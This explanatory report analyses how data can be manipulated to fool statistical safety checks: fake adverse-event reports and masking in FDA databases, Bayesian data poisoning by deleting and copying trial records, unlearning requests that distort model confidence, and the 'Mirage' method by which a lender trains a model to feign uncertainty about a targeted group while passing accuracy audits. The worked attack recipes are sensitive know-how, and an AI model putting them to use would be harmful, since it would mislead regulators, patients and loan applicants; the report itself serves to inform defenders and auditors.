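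In its guide to best practices, the FDA (2024) tells its staff to adjust thresholds to the severity of the illness and to what they already know about the product. Staff generally read new reports on recently approved drugs every week. They mine the data on these drugs when the manufacturer's periodic safety reports arrive, and on older drugs at least once a year.

### How many false reports it takes

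Suppose the drug above has two genuine reports of liver failure, exactly the expected number (E). Someone then adds invented reports. E stays at 2 throughout the table.

| False reports | Total reports | Raw ratio | Posterior mean | Lower 5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.67 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.00 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 9 | 4.5 | 3.33 | 1.81 |
| 8 | 10 | 5.0 | 3.67 | 2.06 |

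With a threshold of 2, the raw ratio triggers an alarm after two false reports, the posterior mean after three, and the lower bound after eight. The lower bound rises more slowly because a few reports could easily arise by chance. With five reports, the model still assigns a probability of more than 5% to a true ratio below 1.

The attack is also partly an overconfidence attack, because the false reports reduce the standard deviation of λ from 58% of its mean to 30%.

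Eight reports is still not many. The filter protects against random error, which matters less as reports accumulate, but invented reports all push the estimate in the same direction. The cautious rule also adds relatively less protection for a widely used drug. With 20 genuine reports and 20 expected, it takes 21 false reports to raise the mean to 2 and 33 to raise the lower bound to 2. The cautious rule therefore increases the number of false reports needed by about half, compared with nearly tripling it in the smaller example.

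The FDA may use a lower threshold for new drugs and serious illnesses, because missing a real danger would be worse than a false alarm. But a lower threshold also lets an attacker succeed with fewer false reports. In the smaller example, four would be enough if the lower bound only had to reach 1.

### How an alarm goes quiet

Now suppose all ten reports are genuine. The bound is 2.06, just enough for an alarm. If E rises from 2 to 3, the bound falls to 1.54 and the alarm stops, although the same ten people had liver failure.

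E can rise either if the drug receives 100 more reports about unrelated complaints, taking its total from 200 to 300, or if reports of liver failure for other products rise by about 5,000. All of these reports could be true. Withholding far fewer reports has the same effect. If a manufacturer illegally withheld one of the ten reports, the bound would fall to 1.81.

### What the real method adds

The actual method uses a mixture of two gamma distributions as its prior, usually one for the many unremarkable combinations and a wider one for the few with high ratios. This shrinks strong associations less. With ten reports and an expected count of 0.1, the raw ratio is 100. The simple prior shrinks it to 10, but a mixture can leave it much closer to 100.

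In this empirical Bayes method, the software estimates the mixture's five parameters from the whole database, so a few false reports can hardly change the prior. The software can calculate expected counts separately by variables such as age, sex and year of report, then add them up. It also gives the geometric mean of λ, which is slightly lower than the ordinary mean. In the simplified example, the geometric mean would pass 2 after four false reports, while the ordinary mean would pass it after three.

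The drug's own reports also count towards E. Eight false reports raise E from 2 to 2.08, which lowers the final bound from 2.06 to 2.00, so the attack only just succeeds. The older proportional reporting ratio compares the drug with all other products, so the drug's own reports are not in the comparison group.

### Who would want an alarm, and who would want silence

People who sue a manufacturer can use an alarm to argue that the company should have warned them, and a competitor might win customers. A short seller, who profits when a share price falls, might need only news of the alarm. The FDA publishes a quarterly list of potential signals. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* stresses that a listing doesn't mean the drug has the risk, but investors may sell anyway.

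Campaigners against a drug or vaccine may not need to trigger an alarm. In March 2026 the FDA began replacing its separate adverse-event databases with a single one that publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, so anyone can quote the raw counts before the filter shrinks them or a reviewer reads the reports.

A manufacturer gains when no alarm is raised because it can keep selling the drug without a new warning. Much of the harm from false and missed alarms falls on patients, who may give up a useful medicine or keep taking a harmful one.

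For competitors and short sellers, this argument rests only on motive. Isolated false reports do happen. In the 2000s James Laidler, an American doctor, described reporting to the US vaccine database that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. He wanted to show how little checking there was. The database accepted the report, and its staff later contacted him and deleted it only with his permission. The studies of lawsuits and publicity described below find far larger distortions, but none documents anyone flooding a database with invented reports. They also don't check whether the patients exist, so they would probably have missed a careful fraud.

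### Lawsuits and publicity

Reports often multiply after a lawsuit, a safety warning or press coverage, a pattern researchers call stimulated reporting. In *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can distort an estimate. They searched 20.7 million FDA reports for drugs linked to osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue that has lost its blood supply. One of these drugs was tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV medicine facing mass litigation in the United States over bone and kidney injuries.

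Qi and colleagues mainly used the reporting odds ratio, which compares the odds that a report on a given drug mentions osteonecrosis with the odds for other drugs. For tenofovir, the ratio was 157.9. Lawyers had filed 84.5% of the tenofovir cases, and when the researchers counted only reports from health professionals, the ratio fell to 6.33. It was 6.24 in Canada's database and 10.5 in Japan's.

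The lawsuits therefore seem to have inflated the American figure about 25-fold, but they probably didn't create the association, since a ratio of 6 is still high. That ratio doesn't show that the drug caused the damage, because people with HIV are more prone to osteonecrosis for other reasons. A lawyer's report may also describe a real patient whose doctor never filed a report.

Other drugs show a similar pattern. *Post-marketing safety of pentosan polysulfate sodium*, a study of a bladder medicine, found that lawyers had filed 49.2% of the reports and consumers 30.1%. Reports on the heartburn drug ranitidine peaked in 2021, and *Gynecological malignancy signal triage* found that a substantial fraction carried the code for attorneys. That code gives only a lower limit on the number of reports connected with lawsuits, because the database doesn't record whether a patient is suing and some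 of these reports reach the FDA through consumers or manufacturers.

Political opinion may also affect who files a report. Asch, Luo and Chen (2024), in *Reports of COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events in Predominantly Republican vs Democratic States*, analysed 620,456 reports on adults. When a state's Republican vote share was ten points higher, the odds that a vaccinated person had a report of a severe event were 25% higher. There was no such link for flu vaccines. The study compares states, not individuals, and it doesn't show whether Republicans reported too much or Democrats too little. It gives no evidence that anyone lied, but shared beliefs can bias thousands of sincere reports in the same direction, and shrinkage can't remove that bias.

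Stimulated reporting on one drug can also hide the side effects of others. Qi and colleagues checked 34 common medicines, such as statins and allergy pills, that have no plausible link to osteonecrosis. The medicines' median reporting odds ratio was 0.16, as if they protected the bones. A few other drugs, including those involved in lawsuits, accounted for so many osteonecrosis reports that everything else looked safe by comparison. Removing the dominant drugs raised the other estimates about 2.35-fold. A drug with a corrected ratio of 2 would have shown about 0.85 before the correction.

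### Masking during the pandemic

Statisticians call this effect masking. It became a public controversy because reports about COVID-19 vaccines dominated VAERS, the US vaccine database, soon after the vaccines were introduced. They made up about 91% of the adult reports that Asch and colleagues compared.

Suppose two vaccines account for 80% of the reports in a database, and an illness appears five times as often in their reports as in those for other vaccines. The database average is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1, or 4.2 times the rate for other vaccines. Each vaccine's ratio to that average is 5/4.2, or 1.19. Even if the illness appeared a hundred times as often, the ratio would stay below 1.25. More reports would only narrow the model's margin of error around the wrong figure. If products with the same side effect supply more than half of the reports, their ratios can't reach an alarm threshold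 of 2.

In *Signaling COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events*, Harpaz, DuMouchel and colleagues (2022) showed that masking could hide or delay real vaccine signals. Masking was rare among all possible combinations but much more likely for COVID-19 vaccines. Regression methods, which estimate the effects of many products at once, partly solved the problem.

How US agencies dealt with masking is disputed. Wiseman, who has been an expert witness in related lawsuits, said in Senate testimony that VAERS procedures required the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to use the proportional reporting ratio, while the FDA used the empirical Bayes method. A *BMJ* investigation in September 2026 reported that CDC leaders had relied only on the Bayesian results. According to *When statistical models fail* (Fung, 2026), the Bayesian method produced no signals, while the proportional ratio produced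 them everywhere.

Fung, a statistician, blames the Bayesian method's very conservative assumptions for hiding the signal. For illnesses with many reports, masking seems a better explanation. With 500 reports and 420 expected, the simple prior changes the ratio by less than 0.001, so shrinkage can hardly be the cause.

Lucas (2026), in *Senate Report*, describes a related allegation by a Senate subcommittee with a Republican chairman. The subcommittee alleges that officials ignored Ana Szarfman, an FDA scientist who had worked with DuMouchel on a version that corrects for masking and had found "dozens" of statistically significant signals. Gorski (2026), in *Once again, The BMJ, wittingly or unwittingly, reinforces an antivax narrative*, objects that the *BMJ* article revives an old claim of vaccine opponents.

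The vaccine researcher Helen Petousis-Harris takes a middle position in comments collected by Tribe (2026) in *Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring*. If regulators had understood the problem and discouraged alternatives, she thinks that would deserve serious scrutiny. But in her view, the failure of one algorithm doesn't mean the whole safety system failed or the vaccines caused every reported illness. The algorithm missed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, but other analyses of VAERS and other safety systems identified it in 2021.

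Honest reports were enough to produce this masking, without any attack on the database. If officials did choose a method because it produced no alarm, they would have manipulated the choice of model rather than the data.

### Checking the reports

The first defence is to remove duplicates. Qi and colleagues removed 4.1 million of 24.8 million rows because they shared a case number with another row. Updating a case can add a row, so these duplicates are not evidence of abuse. The check misses duplicates with different case numbers, which can occur when a patient's case arrives through several channels. When they compared dates, sex and country among records with a known time of onset, Qi and colleagues found likely duplicates in about 10%. Neither check would catch invented patients with different details.

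Another option is to count only health professionals' reports, but this discards side effects that patients notice and doctors don't record. *Impact of Reporter Type on Signal Detection of Cancer Therapy-Induced Alopecia* found a much weaker link between the cancer drug docetaxel and hair loss when it counted only professionals' reports. It concludes that lawsuits and other reporting bias had inflated the signal. But it suggests that doctors may pay less attention to hair loss than to life-threatening side effects, so their reports may understate the link.

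Some researchers count a signal only if four different statistical methods all detect it. This makes a false alarm harder to create, but it also makes a real one easier to suppress, because an attacker has to defeat only one of the four methods. The FDA tells its staff to use several approaches together and warns that a lack of unusual reporting doesn't cancel a signal found another way.

After an alarm, FDA reviewers also define what counts as a case, read the reports, and may ask for more details or an autopsy report. This review would expose many crude fakes, but reviewers may accept a health professional's diagnosis even when the report gives no test results. As with the flooded radiologists, false reports could also delay work on real ones, and a 2023 article in The BMJ described VAERS as understaffed. Knowingly filing a false VAERS report is a federal crime, which should deter some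 people, though investigators would first have to notice that the report was false.

Health records provide the strongest check because a false report doesn't create a hospital stay or an insurance claim. Through its Sentinel system, the FDA can compare how often an illness occurs in people who took a drug and in similar people who didn't. Such a study can also find a side effect that masking has hidden, if someone thinks to look for it. But it takes time, and even large databases may contain too few cases of very rare illnesses.

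The result also has to reach the public. ASCP's *FDA Officials Block Publication Of Studies Supporting Safety Of COVID-19, Shingles Vaccines* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that FDA officials had blocked publication of several studies by the agency's own scientists. The scientists had analysed millions of patient records and found that serious side effects were very rare. Medical journals had already accepted two of the studies when the scientists were told to withdraw them.

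## Trial data: reversing a Bayesian conclusion with 20 records

Someone who holds a study's data before the analysis can change its conclusion by deleting a few genuine records and copying others. Unlike filing false side-effect reports, this requires no invented patients. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) shows how to choose those records. In one of its tests, 20 changes to a dataset of 16,560 businesses turned an inconclusive result about small loans into an apparent benefit.

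This is a poisoning attack, so it affects everything the analyst later concludes from the posterior, whereas an applicant who misstates an income affects only one prediction.

### How the attack chooses its records

The method gives every record a whole-number weight w_i. A weight of 0 deletes the record, 1 leaves it alone and 2 adds a copy. The analyst, who suspects nothing, then arrives at the posterior

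π_w(θ | X) ∝ π(θ) × ∏ π(X_i | θ)^(w_i)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and X for the data. The attacker picks a target posterior π_A(θ), which describes what the analyst should end up believing, and solves

minimise KL( π_A ‖ π_w ), subject to Σ|w_i − 1| ≤ B and w_i ≤ L

B limits the total number of deletions and copies, and L limits how often any one record may appear. The attacker needs samples from the target but not a formula for it, and can get those samples by fitting the analyst's model to a doctored version of the data. For the microcredit trial, Carreau and colleagues added 10,000 to the profit of every business in the loan group and used the resulting posterior as the target.

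The search depends on how the divergence changes when the weight of record i goes up slightly. This slope is the difference between two average log-likelihoods:

E_{π_w}[log π(X_i | θ)] − E_{π_A}[log π(X_i | θ)]

The first average measures how well the record fits the analyst's current posterior, and the second measures how well it fits the target. If the record fits the target better, the slope is negative, and adding a copy of the record moves the analyst's posterior closer to the target. If the record fits the target worse, deleting it moves the posterior closer.

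Carreau and colleagues compare several search methods. The one they used on the microcredit trial makes one change at a time:

1. Start with a weight of 1 for every record.
2. Draw samples from the current posterior and from the target, and estimate the slope for each record.
3. Estimate how much one deletion or copy of each record would reduce the divergence. This is the size of the slope minus half the variance of the record's log-likelihood under the current posterior. The variance term allows for the slope changing during a full step.
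4. Make the most useful change that the limits allow.
5. Repeat with the new posterior until no change helps or the budget runs out.

The hospital that recorded one rash among ten patients had a posterior of Beta(3, 17), with a mean of 15%. Suppose the attacker's target is Beta(2, 18), the posterior the hospital would have reached if no patient had developed a rash. The slope is 0.50 for the rash record and −0.06 for each of the others, so the search first deletes the rash record, which lowers the mean to 10.5%. It then copies one of the other records and reaches the target exactly, with a mean of 10%. The dataset again has ten records, so counting them would not reveal the attack.

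### The microcredit trial

The Mexican trial, published in 2015, randomly assigned 16,560 businesses to either a group with access to microcredit or a control group. Carreau and colleagues fitted a simple model with very weak priors, in which each group's profits follow a normal distribution around the group's average. The effect of microcredit is the difference between the two averages.

| Dataset | Mean effect on profit | Standard deviation | 95% credible interval |
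|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −4.71 | 6.02 | about −16.5 to 7.1 |
| One deletion, modest target | −3.67 | 5.62 | about −14.7 to 7.3 |
| 20 changes, extreme target | 6.28 | 3.22 | 0.02 to 12.43 |

The first two intervals are calculated from the means and standard deviations. Carreau and colleagues say the original interval only slightly crosses zero, which seems too strong. By these figures, the original analysis gave about a 22% probability that microcredit raised profits. A cautious policymaker would have seen no good evidence for expanding the programme, and none that it did harm.

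After 20 changes, or 0.12% of the data, that probability was about 97.5%. The interval now lay just above zero, so a policymaker who checks only whether it includes zero would conclude that microcredit works. The search took about 160 seconds on a large server.

The attack also cut the standard deviation nearly in half, so it made the analyst overconfident as well as wrong. One drawback for the attacker was that the estimated noise in profits changed visibly too. When Carreau and colleagues allowed one deletion and set a modest target, the search didn't delete the most extreme business in the dataset. Deleting it would have moved the effect in the intended direction but changed the noise estimate too much. With the extreme target, the search deleted that business despite the change in the noise estimate.

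### Why so few records suffice

That single business partly explains the reversal. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) had already found in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* that one record out of about 16,500 determines the sign of the effect in this trial. If about half the businesses were in each group, the effect's standard deviation of 6.02 implies that profits typically vary by about 390 around the group average. For the removal of one loan-group record to bring the effect from −4.71 to zero, that record would have to be about 39,000 below the group average, or 100 times the typical variation. It would account for roughly 60% of the variance in profits.

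A normal distribution practically rules out such a value, so the model describes these data poorly. Profits are heavy-tailed, meaning a few businesses make or lose far more than the rest, and those few have a very large effect on the average.

The effect is also tiny compared with the variation between businesses, and this would matter even if profits were normal. Suppose an attacker deletes the fraction α of records that most favour the current result. The estimate then moves by about

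standard error × √N × φ(z_α)

where N is the number of records and φ(z_α) is the height of the normal curve at the point that cuts off a tail of size α. For 1% of the records, φ(z_α) is 0.027. In a study of 16,560 businesses, deleting the right 1% would therefore shift the estimate by about 3.4 standard errors. Losing a random 1% would typically shift it by only 0.1.

The factor √N also explains why large studies aren't safe. A study 100 times as large has a standard error one tenth as big, but deleting the right 1% of its records shifts its estimate just as far as in the smaller study. The credible interval gets narrower and doesn't reflect this sensitivity to deletion.

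By the same formula, if profits were normally distributed, an attacker who could both delete and copy records would need about 30 changes to reverse the sign of the microcredit effect and about 120 to push the whole interval above zero. The attack on the real data needed 20. The heavy tail therefore reduced the number of changes needed by a factor of about six, but a small effect in noisy data would have been fairly easy to reverse even without it.

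### A stronger result takes more tampering

Carreau and colleagues also attacked a model of Boston house prices, fitted to 404 records with 13 characteristics each. They wanted the analyst to believe that the number of rooms hardly affects the price. The coefficient for rooms fell from 3.2 to 0.8 with 30 changes (about 7% of the records), and its posterior lay close to zero with 50 (12%).

The search mostly deleted records of expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few. It also copied the record of an unusual house with many rooms and a middling price. The coefficient for the age of a house hardly changed, so an analyst checking it would have found no sign of trouble.

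The attacker didn't need to know the analyst's prior. Attacks designed for one prior worked about as well on models with another, because with several hundred records the data mattered more than the prior. A very firm prior did limit the damage. When the analyst's prior for the coefficient was centred on 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, 30 changes lowered the estimate only to about 1.4, compared with 0.6 or 0.7 under two vaguer priors. But this prior happened to be centred close to the right answer, and an equally firm prior centred on a wrong answer would have protected that answer just as well.

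In a simulation with 100 records and a true slope of 0.3, ten changes had almost no effect when the points lay close to the line. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, ten changes cut the estimated slope to about 0.05.

### An attack or a fragile study?

Broderick and colleagues developed a similar method to check whether a study's conclusion depends on a handful of records, with no attacker in mind. This matters because surveyors may fail to find some people, and the population that a policy affects always differs a little from the one in the study. If a conclusion no longer holds after 0.1% of the sample is removed, it is weak evidence about people outside the study.

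There are more than a billion ways to remove four records from 400, so testing them all at one second per analysis would take over 33 years. For each record, Broderick and colleagues instead calculate how much the result would change if that record counted slightly less. They rank the records by this influence and add up the largest values until the total is enough to change the conclusion. Repeating the analysis once without those records shows whether the conclusion does change. Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal*, extended the approach to Bayesian models fitted by sampling. The microcredit model that Carreau and colleagues attacked comes from this work.

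Some well-known results turned out to be fragile. In a trial of Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, removing less than 1% of the records could reverse the sign of some effects on health. Other results withstood the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data. Trimming outliers didn't always make results less fragile, and a more complex Bayesian analysis of seven microcredit trials was also sensitive. Broderick and colleagues recommend treating fragile results as less likely to apply to somewhat different populations, rather than discarding them.

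The microcredit attack looks less impressive because the trial had never established the sign of the effect, and omitting one record could have changed the sign of the estimate. Removing records on purpose is still an attack, since a policymaker who sees an interval of 0.02 to 12.43 is still misled. But the 0.12% figure reflects the study's weakness at least as much as the method's strength. The housing result is better evidence of how well the method works against a solid conclusion, and there the attacker had to alter one record in fourteen.

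Carreau and colleagues' method adds to the earlier work because it can steer the whole posterior while leaving most of it undisturbed, whereas a search for the most influential records usually targets one number. But limiting side effects can make an attack weaker. In a test on spam messages, a crude attack that ignored side effects needed only 10 changes for the model to give a probability above 90% that the word "send" pointed to a genuine message. The more careful searches never reached that level.

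### Changing only the uncertainty

In another simulation, Carreau and colleagues tried to change the standard deviation of a slope without changing its mean. Deleting 25 of 100 records doubled the standard deviation, and 40 changes nearly tripled it. Lowering it was harder, as 35 or more changes reduced it by only about a quarter and moved the mean away from its original value.

The model's formula explains the difference. The precision of the slope is

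Λ = Λ₀ + Σ w_i x_i²

where Λ₀ comes from the prior and x_i is the predictor's value in record i. Records far from the centre supply most of this sum. If the predictor is normally distributed, the most extreme quarter of the records supply about 72% of it, so deleting them leaves 28% and raises the standard deviation by a factor of about 1.9. Copies can't achieve as much. Even if the attacker copied all 100 records once, the sum would only double and the standard deviation would fall by 29%.

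This limit applies when the noise estimate stays about the same. In the microcredit trial, the attack nearly halved the standard deviation with 20 changes because it removed records that had made profits look so variable. Datasets with a few extreme values, which are common in medical costs and insurance claims, are therefore good targets for an attacker who wants to create false certainty.

### What this means for a drug trial

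A Bayesian drug trial may succeed or fail on whether a single posterior probability reaches a threshold, so an attacker only has to move that probability across it. Suppose 98 of 200 patients recover on the drug and 80 of another 200 recover on a placebo. Under flat priors, the probability that the drug works better is about 96.5%, so the trial fails if it requires 97.5%.

Deleting the records of four patients who took the drug and didn't recover, 1% of the participants, raises the probability to about 97.7%, and the trial succeeds. If 120 patients had recovered with the drug, someone who wanted the trial to fail would have to delete about 40 of their records.

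A sponsor, the company that pays for a trial and owns the drug, has a reason to want those four records removed because approval can be worth billions. An employee's bonus or shares may also depend on approval. Patients would be taking a drug that may not work, and they or their insurers would pay for it.

A trial site, such as a clinic that recruits patients, usually gains from having more records, whatever they show, because it often earns a fee for each patient. In a blinded trial, it doesn't know who received the drug, so it can't choose which records to delete to favour one side. Patients invented without that knowledge would tend to make the two groups look alike and hide a real effect.

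Aventis, the manufacturer of the antibiotic Ketek, ran a safety trial with about 24,000 patients and paid doctors up to $400 for each one. Anne Kirkman Campbell, a doctor in Alabama, enrolled about 400 and invented data for many of them. In 2004 a court sentenced her to 57 months in prison. The trial wasn't Bayesian, and she seems to have wanted the fees rather than any particular result. Her case doesn't show that anyone has used an algorithm to choose which records to falsify.

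### What the FDA asks for

On 12 January 2026, the FDA announced its draft guidance on Bayesian trials. It isn't binding, and companies may propose other approaches. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) groups the core expectations under success criteria, prior distributions and advance tests of how the design performs.

According to the draft, a sponsor should fix and justify the prior before the trial. The sponsor may set the success threshold so that a useless drug would pass no more than 2.5% of the time. The FDA expects simulations of how often the design would reach the right answer, including under pessimistic assumptions. After the trial, the sponsor should repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors and submit its code, software versions and the random seeds needed to reproduce the calculation.

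The draft has extra safeguards for priors that borrow results from earlier studies. The sponsor should list every source it used or excluded, give its reasons, and show that it didn't select only favourable ones. This guards against a larger version of the same attack, in which someone deletes whole studies instead of single patients' records.

None of this tests what would happen if a few patients' records disappeared. The draft refers to international guidance on missing data, which calls for tests of the assumptions about absent results, but those tests concern data that the sponsor admits are missing. Code and seeds let the FDA reproduce an analysis exactly, but if the data had been poisoned, the FDA would get the same poisoned result.

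Borrowing from earlier results could make tampering more effective in some trials. The FDA says Bayesian methods may be especially valuable for rare diseases and for children, where patients are few. One method it describes uses a mixture prior, which relies more on earlier results when the new data resemble them. Suppose adults had an average benefit of 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and the prior gives equal weight to this result and to a vague alternative centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 20. A small trial in children finds a benefit of 3, with a standard error of 3. The model gives the adult result a weight of 46% and estimates a benefit of 5.2. If someone deletes enough unfavourable records to raise the children's result to 5, the weight rises to 69% and the estimate to 7.3. The estimate rises slightly more than the children's result did because the deletions also increased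 the weight on the adult result.

With fixed borrowing, where the model relies fully on the adult result as its prior, the estimate would have moved only from 7.8 to 8.5, but the model would also have largely ignored the children's data. The FDA notes that mixture priors and similar methods protect against a conflict between old and new data, which is a good reason both to use them and to check the new records closely.

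Companies may resist further tests. RAPS reports that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, worried that sponsors could find some of the expected documentation and sensitivity analyses too burdensome. A check for influential records would add fairly little work because it mostly reuses the original analysis.

### Deletion requests under privacy law

An outsider may be able to get records deleted by asking, because laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people request the deletion of their personal data. A company that has trained a model on those data may also try to remove their influence from the model. Methods for doing this without retraining the model from scratch are called machine unlearning.

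Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities*, tested what a malicious person could achieve with such requests. The attacker poses as an ordinary contributor and chooses which training images to withdraw to change the model's confidence about certain other images without changing its answers. As in Carreau and colleagues' attack, each record has a weight, but here the attacker can only keep or delete the record. To make a model underconfident, the attack narrows the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two answers. It also tries to keep the new probabilities close to those of typical images so they don't look suspicious.

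Qian and colleagues measured the damage with expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Of the methods they tested, Monte Carlo dropout was the closest to a Bayesian neural network. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, an attack that caused both overconfidence and underconfidence raised the error of a network using this method from 0.12 to 0.31. When random images were deleted instead, the error was 0.11. On a collection with 100 kinds of objects, the same attack raised the error less, from 0.23 to 0.29.

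The researchers also attacked a skin-image model that gives a list of plausible diagnoses. Making the model underconfident lengthens the list, so a doctor has more possibilities to rule out. Two existing defences, including adversarial training, failed to stop the attacks. An attacker without access to the model can train substitutes and choose deletions that work on those.

The practical obstacle is controlling enough records. Most people can withdraw only their own, so the attacker would need many accomplices or fake accounts, or would have to be an organisation that supplied data in bulk. Drug trials are also better protected than commercial models, because EU law makes an exception when deletion would seriously impair scientific research, and the FDA expects trials to keep the data they collected before a participant withdrew. This attack therefore seems more useful against a company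 that trains a diagnostic app on its customers' photographs.

### Making a deletion visible

Carreau and colleagues point out that removing duplicates is a weak defence. Some datasets contain genuine duplicates, and an attacker doesn't have to use copies. Copies may also differ slightly from the originals. In 2021 a preprint server withdrew an Egyptian trial of ivermectin against COVID-19 after critics reported that at least 79 patient records looked like clones of others, some with a field or two changed.

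A randomised trial has a better defence, because participants each receive a number when they are assigned a treatment. If an independent party keeps the list of these numbers, anyone can compare it with the final dataset and find the missing patients. US rules on electronic trial records also require a time-stamped log of entries, changes and deletions that preserves the earlier values. This audit trail helps only if the person who wants to delete records can't disable or alter it. The trial team can also give a regulator a digital fingerprint of the dataset as soon as data collection ends, so that the regulator can detect any later change.

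These checks establish that someone deleted a record, but that person may claim a good reason. A business with losses 100 times the typical variation looks like a typing error, and many analysts would remove it in good faith. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the results, can settle such cases in advance. Researchers should state in the plan which records they will exclude and how they will treat extreme values. They could also specify a model with heavier tails than the normal distribution, which would give the extreme business far less influence. For microcredit, that choice also matters for policy, since a policymaker may need to know about a few ruinous losses.

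Auditors could then use the method of Broderick and colleagues to choose which records to check. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the method to biomedical data, explains that it works best when only a few records matter. Those are the cases that should worry an auditor. If removing four patients would turn a successful trial into a failure, the auditor can compare those four files with the hospital's own records, which would expose a copied or invented patient. The method can't flag a deleted patient, so the auditor would still need the independent record of who joined the trial.

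## A lender that makes its own model unsure of chosen applicants

A lender controls how its own model is trained, so it can manipulate the model's uncertainty without altering anyone's records. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, describe a lender that trains its model to give uncertain predictions for applicants it would rather not serve. Because of this uncertainty, the lender sends them to a burdensome review, where many may give up, so it rarely has to refuse them.

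This stretches the usual threat model, in which the attacker is somebody other than the model's owner. The lender knows everything about the model and doesn't alter any applicant's file, so a perturbation budget makes no sense here. Its main constraint is the risk that an auditor or regulator notices. The applicants bear the loss. (An outsider who floods radiologists with uncertain scans also lowers a model's confidence, but has to get at the scans first.)

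The evidence comes from an experiment, and Rabanser and colleagues give no example of a lender that has done this. Their models are ordinary neural networks, not Bayesian ones. The "confidence" is a softmax score, which a lender can compare with a threshold just as it would a Bayesian estimate.

### Review instead of refusal

Suppose 100 people apply from a group the lender doesn't want as customers. The model is unsure about all of them, so the lender asks for more documents and interviews. Sixty give up, and the lender approves 30 of the remaining 40 and refuses 10. Its refusal rate for the group is only 10%, although 70 people didn't get a loan. A regulator who looks for discrimination in refusals would find little evidence of it.

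A lender might turn away people who could repay out of prejudice, or because their loans would be too small to be worth the paperwork. It could write a rule that sends the group to review, but anyone who read the rule would see what it did. A low confidence score looks like ordinary caution, so the lender has an innocent explanation if someone asks why so many of these applicants end up in review.

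### The Mirage training objective

Rabanser and colleagues call their attack Mirage. The lender first trains an honest model and calibrates it, then trains it further with a different penalty for the targeted group:

- outside the group: −log f(y | x)
- inside the group: KL( f(· | x) ‖ t_ε(· | x, y) )

Here f gives the model's probabilities for an applicant with data x, and y is what actually happened, such as repayment or default. The first penalty is the usual one, which rewards a high probability for the true outcome. The second pulls the probabilities towards a target distribution t_ε, which gives

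- ε + (1 − ε)/C to the correct class
- (1 − ε)/C to each of the others

where C is the number of classes. With two classes and ε = 0.2, the correct class gets 0.2 + 0.4, or 60%, and the other gets 40%. If the lender reviews every case below 70% confidence, an applicant whom the model puts at 60% goes to review even though the predicted label is right.

The lender knows how past loans turned out but not whether a new applicant will repay, so the model has to rely on similar past borrowers. If a share p of them repaid, the second penalty is smallest when the log-odds of repayment are

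(2p − 1) × log(0.6/0.4)

For p = 0.94 this gives a 59% probability of repayment, and for p = 0.7 it gives 54%. Both applicants go to review, but the model still predicts repayment for both. ε can't be zero, because the target would then be 50% for everyone, the logarithm would be zero, and the model would not be trained to favor the right answer.

Rabanser and colleagues also prove that a lender could lower confidence by adding neurons to a finished network. If an applicant's data fall within chosen ranges, these neurons add fixed amounts to the network's outputs. Everyone else's results stay the same. But a fixed shift that lowers a 95% chance of repayment to 60% would lower an 88% chance to about 37%, which reverses the prediction. Finer control needs more neurons, so retraining is more practical.

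Mirage can also be applied to models that predict an amount and a variance. Training pushes the variance for the targeted group towards a high value chosen by the lender. The lender described at the start of the report could use this version to cause, itself, the rise in standard deviation that sends a good customer to review. Rabanser and colleagues tested this version only on an artificial curve. Their training objective has no term to keep the forecast accurate inside the targeted region, so a lender would probably have to add one.

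### The test on loan data

In the credit experiment, the model predicts whether a borrower will repay. The target was people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, 2.16% of all cases. (The paper cites a well-known German dataset, but that has only 1,000 loans and no credit scores, while the test alone used 9,000 records. The data probably come from somewhere else.)

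With ε = 0.2, the attack hardly changed accuracy, which went from 91.71% to 91.78% overall and from 93.61% to 93.73% inside the group. The expected calibration error rose from 0.0094 to 0.0292.

The table shows the results for other values of ε. The "band" is the range of confidence scores around the target. The overlap measures how much the confidence scores of targeted applicants coincide with those of other applicants, so the lender can separate the two groups more easily when the overlap is lower.

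| ε | Target confidence | Accuracy in the group | Overall calibration error | Error in the targeted band | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 51.34% | 0.0138 | 0.0254 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 93.73% | 0.0292 | 0.1135 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 93.68% | 0.0201 | 0.0728 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 93.88% | 0.0153 | 0.0419 | 0.49 |

A lender that chooses a higher ε is harder to catch but gains less from the attack. At ε = 0.5, most of the targeted applicants would pass a 70% threshold. To send them to review, the lender would have to raise the threshold above 75%, which would also send more ordinary customers to review.

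The attack also seems to affect people outside the targeted group. That group makes up 2.16% of the cases, and the model's confidence can't fall below 50% when there are only two possible answers. The targeted applicants can therefore add at most about 0.009 to the overall calibration error, less than half of the actual rise. Rabanser and colleagues note that people just outside a targeted region also lose some confidence, because a neural network's predictions change smoothly. A 36-year-old with a similar file might be sent to review by accident.

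Mirage also worked in the other experiments. One targeted married people in professional jobs in a model that predicts income, and another targeted white men in one that predicts age from photographs. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 percentage points in either experiment.

### What an accuracy audit misses

Like Galil and El-Yaniv's attack on photographs, Mirage changes almost none of the predicted labels, so an auditor can't detect it by checking accuracy, even within the targeted group.

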